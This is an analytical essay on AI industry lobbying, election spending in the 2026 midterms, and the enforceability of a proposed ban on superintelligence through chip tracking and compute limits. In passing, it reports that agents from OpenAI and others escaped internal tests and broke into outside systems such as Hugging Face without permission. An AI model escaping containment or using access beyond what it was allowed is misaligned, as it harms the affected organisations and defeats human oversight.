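OpenAI's founders started from an assumption much like Bostrom's conjecture. When they announced the laboratory in December 2015, they predicted that researchers would keep removing limits on what AI could do until, in the extreme case, it matched people at virtually every intellectual task (OpenAI, 2015). They found the possible damage as hard to imagine as the possible benefit. They argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", and they hoped to build it.

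Szilard had made much the same argument in 1939, but he feared a particular enemy. OpenAI's founders named nobody, and their argument applied as long as somebody less careful might develop the technology first. Their main guarantee was that OpenAI, as a non-profit, did not have to earn a return. Donors pledged $1 billion. A little over three years later, Brockman and Sutskever announced a new legal structure in *The OpenAI Mission*, largely so that OpenAI could raise more capital.

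*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety and helped to found Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company was building a technology that worried it. The company warned that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to behave reliably, and that a race could push companies or governments to deploy systems they could not trust. But it argued that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them could prove it.

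Anthropic admitted that such work could speed up the technology it feared. It had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022, but released it only after the best public systems had nearly caught up.

Matuschak objects in *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes, that the company said nothing about incentives. Its founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, so a claim that they would resist needed a long defence. Anthropic conceded that it might be "biased by our work on AI development". It also promised that if safety proved unsolvable, it would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". DuPont made a similar promise about CFCs in the 1970s and acted on it in 1988, after outside scientists had produced the evidence. Anthropic would be judging evidence against its own main product, and it expected the signs to be "sudden and hard to spot".

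Anthropic's other answer is that powerful AI is coming anyway. The forum user kouteiheika quotes a company text that calls its strategy a "calculated bet" on having safety-focused laboratories at the frontier, and objects that the real danger is a few rich and powerful people keeping the technology for themselves. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests another problem. Precautions slow a team down, so to stay in front, a careful team has to be better at building AI or cut its precautions. The bet can still succeed if the careful team is better, or if rivals copy its safety methods.

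### Should worried employees leave?

The essay *Devil's Advocate* applies the adverse selection argument to Meta, OpenAI and Google, and urges thoughtful people to join the strongest teams instead of avoiding them. It makes an exception for companies whose whole approach is doomed, because a few more conscientious employees will make no difference there and should spend their time elsewhere.

The Amodeis' departure from OpenAI fits the essay's claim that leaving does not slow a large field. OpenAI carried on, and the departure led to a second company building frontier models (the most capable of their time). It is an imperfect test of the claim, because the Amodeis stayed in the field.

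Employees who stayed at OpenAI had some influence in 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign network that supports light regulation of AI. He dropped plans to give another $25 million after strong protests from employees, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. They could not have put the same pressure on him from outside. But they were protesting political donations, and they went on building the models, as critics of the essay had predicted.

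### Lobbying

Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, registered to lobby the federal government for the first time in 2023. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that in the third quarter of that year Anthropic spent at least $50,000 and Andreessen Horowitz $120,000. OpenAI spent $380,000 over the whole year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*.

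In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, the chipmaker, spent $2.15 million on lobbying in Washington, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that a watchdog group's higher total of $7.5 million is hard to compare with these figures because the companies used different accounting methods. The sums are modest by Washington standards. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

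Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the amount a company spends on lobbying does not show whether it got what it wanted, and that the subjects it lists do not show which side it took. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, but Anthropic has publicly supported tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued against them.

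AI companies tried to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI but failed, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

### Advisers, customers and the race with China

AI companies also have access to the White House. In September 2025 President Donald Trump held a private dinner there for technology and business leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Trump's main AI adviser at the time was David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes a conservative critic who called Sacks "a representative of Big Tech". Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, came from Andreessen Horowitz.

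People have also moved in other directions. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his concern about AI risk, became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. That year OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, on its board. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded Public First, a network that campaigns for stricter AI rules. None of these moves proves capture, since a government that refused to hire anyone with experience at an AI company would understand the technology far less.

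The government can find that experience in few other places. Leung pointed out in 2019 that leading research had moved from government laboratories to private companies with customers worldwide. President Eisenhower could ask Rabi and Bethe for an independent view of the weapons laboratories' claims, but an official who wants a second opinion on a frontier model today needs its developer's permission to test it, and may need a rival company's former employee to interpret the results.

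The companies also want the government to buy their technology. Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, described the government as a gigantic potential customer and a "public validator" of new technology. If the Pentagon buys a model, for example, a bank will worry less about using it.

Competition with China gives the companies an argument that persuades officials of both parties. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Leading the Future's first candidate advertisement never mentioned AI directly but promised investment in American technology to beat China. Supporters of regulation use the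 argument too. When Anthropic explained its donations to Public First's advocacy arm, it listed sustaining "America's AI leadership" among the policies it wanted to promote.

The argument has some basis, because Chinese companies do build advanced AI. But it shows only that going slower has a drawback, not that a particular safety rule would slow anyone down much. Most Americans seem willing to accept some delay. In a Gallup poll in September 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

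### Two networks and their donors

The companies' backers spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections than on lobbying. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It wants a single national law on AI that would override state laws. It was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000 in 2024. Leading the Future borrowed Fairshake's method of advertising on subjects that voters cared about, such as immigration, without mentioning the industry (Los Angeles Times,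 *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*).

Public First, the rival network, supports stricter rules and letting states keep their own. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave the network's advocacy arm $40 million. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had forbidden the use of its money for election advertising, which most people had assumed it would fund. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education work, the group can save its other donors' money for elections.

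Neither network has been fully open about its donors. Public First has not disclosed all of its funders. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* notes that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave to Leading the Future in a "personal capacity" while OpenAI said it was staying out of the midterms. The law bars government contractors such as the AI company Perplexity from spending on elections, but Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity. Meta concentrated on state politics and planned to spend $65 million across two super PACs.

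### Why win rates mislead

By Bloomberg's count, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own account, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won. These results look like a clear victory for Leading the Future, which wanted less regulation.

The number of races a group wins is best compared with the number its candidates would have won without its money. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance, it should expect 38 wins from the first set and about three from the second. That is about 41 wins out of 48, even if its money changes nothing.

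Leading the Future mostly backed likely winners in the general election, spending about $10 million, largely in safe seats. It did badly in riskier races. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina each got more than $500,000 and also lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found a week before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

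*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio race, so the total is a poor measure of AI groups' losses. According to White, groups back near-certain winners because a small donation can buy or reward loyalty and also improves the group's win rate.

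In a safe seat, though, the main contest is often the primary, in which a party chooses its candidate. About 74% of the AI groups' spending on federal candidates went to primaries, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office reports that by July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and one had lost. The group's support may have decided some of those primaries. But the AI groups usually support incumbents, who seldom lose primaries, so this record also has to be compared with how often such candidates win anyway.

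Both networks' results partly reflected the national mood. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many Republicans would have lost whatever their views on AI. One arm of Public First spent almost $1.6 million to help Scott Singer, a Florida Republican, win a primary, but he then lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported. Public First did best with Democrats, helping to elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each written a major state law on AI.

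Winning candidates also do not always do what their donors hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and endorsed state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future set out to defeat only one candidate in the primaries, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to be open about their safety practices. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. The network began opposing him that November and eventually spent more than $8 million.

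Its advertisements attacked Bores for working at Palantir, a software company with contracts for immigration enforcement. Bores said he had left because of the immigration work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who sees a colleague lose after sponsoring an AI law may decide not to sponsor one. Fairshake ran such a campaign in 2024, spending $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto.

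Supporters of AI safety responded with more than twice as much money. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports over $19 million from super PACs on Bores's side, including more than $13 million from the Public First network. Employees of AI companies gave over $450,000 directly to his campaign. On 23 June 2026 he lost to Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

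Lasher was already the favourite, so his win cannot simply be credited to Leading the Future. The district's retiring congressman and the state's governor had both endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. When Leading the Future entered the race, Bores had a 10% chance on the prediction market Kalshi and Lasher had 61%. On the day before the vote, Bores had 31% and Lasher 68%. Bores's chances had therefore tripled while the industry spent $8 million against him. The attacks brought him press coverage and donations, which may have helped him more than the advertisements hurt. It is also possible that the attacks hurt him overall while something else helped, such as the $19 million or the withdrawal of weaker candidates, and one race is not enough to tell which happened.

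The campaign probably failed as a warning to other politicians. Lasher told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either, and he promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres. Public First's advocacy arm raised $20 million in the ten days around the vote, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said in October that he would not give again. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

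In the Bores race, a rival group within the AI industry paid for much of the opposition. By contrast, the Chemical Warfare Service's supporters faced hardly any organised opposition in the 1926 fight over poison gas, as Olson would have expected. Bloomberg's reporters describe both networks in the Bores race as unabashed promoters of AI, so the best-funded campaigns offered voters a choice between two ways of building it. Groups with other aims had much less to spend. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules, spent $612,000 against Buckhout.

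### Has the industry captured the government?

The government's treatment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI companies have not simply captured it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of cybersecurity concerns. The models returned on 1 July. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, according to Kommersant, citing the *FT*, and OpenAI limited the release at first. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly did not require a licence. The legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

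Leung predicted in 2019 that the state would tighten its control over AI through tools such as export controls. A government that only served the industry would probably not have pulled a leading company's best products off the market. But officials acted without a new law and reversed the decision in less than three weeks. This kind of control makes access to officials more valuable, because a company's fortunes depend on what a few of them think of it. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that rules on releasing new models became one of the main subjects of AI lobbying after the June order.

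The government has been gentler since. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the pledge morally binding, but nobody can enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission did demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy.

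Some company leaders have asked for rules, which promoters of earlier technologies seldom did. Anthropic gave cautious support to an amended California bill on advanced AI in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and later endorsed other state laws. This is consistent with Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation that benefits them. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for money, staff and customers while they argue about regulation. A company known for caution may lose less from strict rules than its rivals do, though its support may still be sincere. One way to assess such support is to ask whether the rule would make the company do anything expensive that it was not already doing. The same test applies to OpenAI and the investors behind Leading the Future, who say they want a national law with strong guardrails.

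Employee dissent is a weaker sign of independence. At least one OpenAI researcher signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. A few signatures show that companies tolerate dissent, but not what most employees think. Leung expected researchers to lose political influence, but the protests over Brockman's donations suggest that they still have some, at least while companies compete to hire them.

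Public opinion is a much bigger obstacle for the industry. In a CNBC survey before the midterms, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32% wanted development to continue. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, though many people oppose data centres because of electricity bills rather than fear of the technology.

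It is less clear how much AI affects people's votes. Rogelberg cites research from earlier in the year in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance, although it had risen faster than any other. In November, 56% of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Concern probably grew during the year, but people also tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly.

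An unpopular industry can still block a law. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then escape a presidential veto, so opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. Saurav Ghosh, a campaign finance expert, told Scripps News he expected the industry's spending to bring results once the new Congress takes office in January. But Leading the Future also needs Congress to act, because only a federal law can override the state laws it dislikes. If Congress does nothing, the companies avoid strict national rules, but states such as New York and California can keep writing their own.

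## Could a ban on superintelligence be enforced?

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that exceeds human ability in most fields. That summer, several companies had lost control of models they were testing. OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that theirs also got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) discusses a parallel British bill.

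Like the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949, the ban would forbid something that nobody is known to have built. Enforcing it means stopping the work that leads to superintelligence, so somebody has to decide which work that is.

### What the bill forbids

The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, which it defines as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An operation is a single step of arithmetic. Training takes enormous numbers of them because computers must repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the billions of internal values that determine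 what it does.

The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

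The bill's widest prohibition covers systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text, reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. These include the capacity to automate AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and hack into computers.

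Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". That penalty may be too severe to use, because officials whose agencies depend on a company's models would probably look for a reason not to close it.

### A draft agreement between rivals

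The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, but leaves the terms to diplomats. Ten months earlier, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had proposed a full set of terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which advocates such a ban, so they are promoting a cause themselves. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead.

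The agreement bans training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs have no oversight. People may keep using existing models trained with more than 10^24 operations, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the limit at 10^24 training operations because they did not expect models trained with less to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025, and because it left some margin for better algorithms. Some models close to the best at the time had needed slightly more, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24.

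The United States and China would form an executive council to run the agreement, with a technical body under it. Other countries would join later. The restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

### Why chips are the chokepoint

Researchers can take ideas across borders, and software is free to copy. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and very hard to make. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, produce almost all of them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that only a handful of suppliers make the special memory and the machines that print the finest circuits. A new manufacturer would probably need decades to develop a different process.

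Chips resemble enriched uranium in these respects, but they give off no radiation, and ordinary businesses use them every day. Inspectors would also struggle to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, and the sites they visited would hold other secrets. AI therefore belongs to the group of technologies on which Vaynman and Volpe found almost no successful limits.

### From the factory to the training run

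To verify a ban, inspectors would start at the chip factories, recording each new chip and tracking it to a monitored site. Taiwan complicates this because China claims the island, which is not a party to most treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) It would then register the chips' types, quantities and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely, but would need permission to move or destroy them.

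Inside the data centres, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do this remotely, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access.

A developer planning a training run of more than 10^22 operations would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total number of operations. One American and one Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list.

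The limit of 16 chips follows from simple arithmetic:

training time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per chip per second)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone who stayed within the limit on unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the limit on training only very slowly.

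### What counts as superintelligence?

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that there is no technical, scientific or legal test for superintelligence. The sponsors have already changed their wording. Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which might have included products already on sale. The bill as introduced is narrower, covering only systems that exceed people in most domains, but it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

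The list of precursors is much more likely to cover existing systems. Anything that "could lead to" superintelligence counts, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies already make. This seems right, and may be partly what the sponsors want, since Casar said the bill would immediately halt such capabilities. But a ban on possession could also apply to people who have only downloaded a model. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, so these people might be liable without meaning to break the law.

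The draft agreement handles the problem better. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test. But it treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to count the operations used in training. They would not have to prove what the developer intended or what the finished model could do. However, this rule also forbids a great deal of harmless work.

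### How long a secret site must stay hidden

Data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. Finding smaller sites would depend on sales records, mandatory reporting, police work and informants. These methods should work well against a company that is defying its government, but much less well if the government runs the site.

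A site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 10^19 useful operations a second. It would pass the 10^24 limit in 28 hours and reach 10^26 in less than four months. The breach of the ozone treaty went on for about five years before anyone reported it, and even a one-year delay in detecting such a site would be far too long. Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that a project that can succeed quickly needs much closer monitoring.

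Some governments will refuse to open military data centres, even if they have nothing to hide there. The draft allows challenge inspections, but the executive council must approve them by consensus. This would apparently let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

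Informants might help enforce a ban. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, so the companies evidently employ people who might report a violation. A secret state project could choose its staff more carefully, and people with doubts would tend not to join, so it would have few insiders willing to report it.

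If inspectors found a violation, the other parties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Barnett writes that extreme cases might require military force. Force is at least conceivable against a small country, but the most likely violators are the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and would sit on the council.

### A limit that loosens every year

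A limit on operations restricts capability only indirectly, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, then after t years it needs

10^26 ÷ 6^t

That is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. The three-year amount would be legal under the draft's main limit, and 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about eleven months.

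The result depends heavily on the rate of progress, for which Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows how long the same capability would take to fall below each limit.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Below 10^25 (the bill's pause) | Below 10^24 (the draft's ban) | Below 10^22 (the draft's monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
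| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady rate and that new methods work as well in small training runs as in large ones. Neither assumption is certain. It also leaves out the gains in capability that come from letting models work on a problem for longer, which no limit on training would prevent.

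Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually estimated too high, which suggests that officials would need the companies' records to enforce a limit on training compute. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So controlling chips could slow progress by restricting experiments, even if a limit on individual training runs becomes less useful.

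Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because they knew that gains in efficiency would erode their limits. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no alternative if the ban is to last. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for researchers who disappear from public view.

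This is probably the weakest part of the plan. A researcher can work on a better training method without a large data centre, just as biologists could splice genes at a laboratory bench. Tracking people would also be less effective if AI systems did the research. Reason reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

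### Models that people can copy

A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If thieves copied a leading model, or its developer published it, shutting down the original data centre would do very little to stop others from running it.

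This makes it very difficult for the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, as the bill requires. Officials could watch a company erase a model, but could not prove that no other copy survived, since ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors who count uranium have an easier task, because any theft reduces the amount left to count.

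Developers can also train a new model on a stronger one's answers, a method known as distillation. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities, but the computing used to make the stronger model does not count toward the limit. The draft partly deals with this, since inspectors would see the training data for runs above 10^22 operations and could reject the method, though they would not see smaller runs. But if the ban worked, no developer would have a model much stronger than today's to learn from, so distillation would mostly help developers who were behind catch up.

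### Is the chance to restrain AI closing?

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Some involve hardware, such as chips spreading to places where nobody tracks them. Others, such as better algorithms, weaken the limits on training. A third group begins when somebody trains a model that is dangerous or could help build a dangerous one. The rest are political, including dependence on AI and lobbying by AI companies.

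Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, judges that five of the fifteen would be almost impossible to reverse: algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI, and the development, release or independent spread of a dangerous model. If such a model existed, governments would have to monitor the small clusters that could run it as well as the large ones that train new models. He considers company influence reversible, but notes that the companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI, which is another case of adverse selection.

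Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. But this argument would sound equally convincing in any year, including one in which it was already too late. His paper describes Collingridge's dilemma well, but it offers no way to tell whether the world is near the point of no return or past it.

His recommendations are easier to accept, because most would be useful even without a ban, and a government that later decided against one would have lost fairly little. He recommends that governments find out where the chips are, discourage direct sales to small buyers, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and pay for research on monitoring.

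### China, lost benefits and state power

Critics of the bill mostly argue that China would continue its research. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026) quotes Daniel Castro, the president of a technology think tank, who expects China not to follow an American halt. It also quotes Gary Marcus, an AI expert who has testified to the Senate about the technology's risks. Marcus finds parts of the bill "defensible" but called a permanent, unilateral ban on such research too broad.

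The draft agreement supports them on this point. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill would still start its pause before any agreement existed. Export controls on chips might lengthen that time, and an American pause would slow any Chinese company that learns from American models.

Sanders replies that President Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev, so President Donald Trump could negotiate with China's leader, Xi Jinping. The comparison is partly fair, since the 1987 missile treaty did put inspectors on both sides' territory. But those inspectors had a sensor they could use on missiles, and nobody has yet built a trustworthy equivalent for AI chips. The risk that China would cheat is a good reason to oppose a ban without inspections, but a weaker reason to oppose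 an agreement that includes them, because countries want inspections precisely when they expect cheating.

Raus also argues that a ban would stop AI models from improving, and that companies need better models to defend against cyberattacks. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he is excited about its medical uses. The draft would let people keep running existing models and allow exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars. These exceptions would reduce the loss from a ban, but the loss would still grow each year the ban lasted. Whether a ban is worth the loss depends on the chance of catastrophe without one, and experts disagree widely about that.

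The other main objection is that enforcing a ban would give governments too much power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers of AI seriously, but warns that a cabinet department with the power to decide which systems may proceed could use it for political ends. The draft agreement would go further, by having governments track researchers and inspect private data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might end up with unrivalled power.

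That reply compares the ban with the worst outcome of having none, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off. A more immediate argument for the bill is that the government already has considerable power over AI. Officials needed no new law to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. With a statute, companies would at least know the rules in advance, although this one would have to define its terms much better.

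### Where the bill and the talks stand

The Senate version is S. 5493 and the House version is H.R. 10538. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both were still in committee after the November elections. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers, but few have endorsed a full ban. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thinks it might attract some Republicans. A shorter bill would be easier to pass but could be harder to enforce, because companies already use AI to write code and an inspector counting chips could not tell ordinary assistance from self-improvement. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

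Trump could veto either bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. On 22 September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He was proposing the word as a new name for AI in general, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed not to know it had a specific meaning. The remark is therefore weak evidence of his views on the systems the bill would ban, but it leaves little doubt that he opposes a pause.

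He spoke in the week of Xi's state visit to Washington, where AI safety was due to be a central subject. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The draft agreement would require much more, but Scher and colleagues also expect governments to begin with openness and confidence-building, and to add the restrictions in stages.

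### How officials could weaken a ban

Promoters inside the government could greatly weaken a ban before it passed by changing a word or a number. If Congress replaced "could lead to" superintelligence with "will lead to", prosecutors could bring almost no cases. If it raised the threshold for the pause from 10^25 operations to 10^26, the pause would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, judging by Kaplan's statement. Either change would look like a technical correction, and few voters would notice.

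If the bill passed, the president would choose the new department's secretary. Ronald Reagan's first appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency dropped a plan to cap CFC production without changing any law. That tactic would be harder to use against the pause, which would last until the department had its staff and rules. Officials who wanted to end the pause would have a reason to hire quickly and write lenient rules.

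Many of the people qualified to join would come from AI companies or hope to work for them later, and they would decide which systems showed a forbidden characteristic. When the American government left similar decisions about virus research to the agencies that funded it, those agencies referred three projects for review in about five years. The companies that received charters would be a small group with a great deal at stake, the kind of group Stigler expected to win over its regulator.

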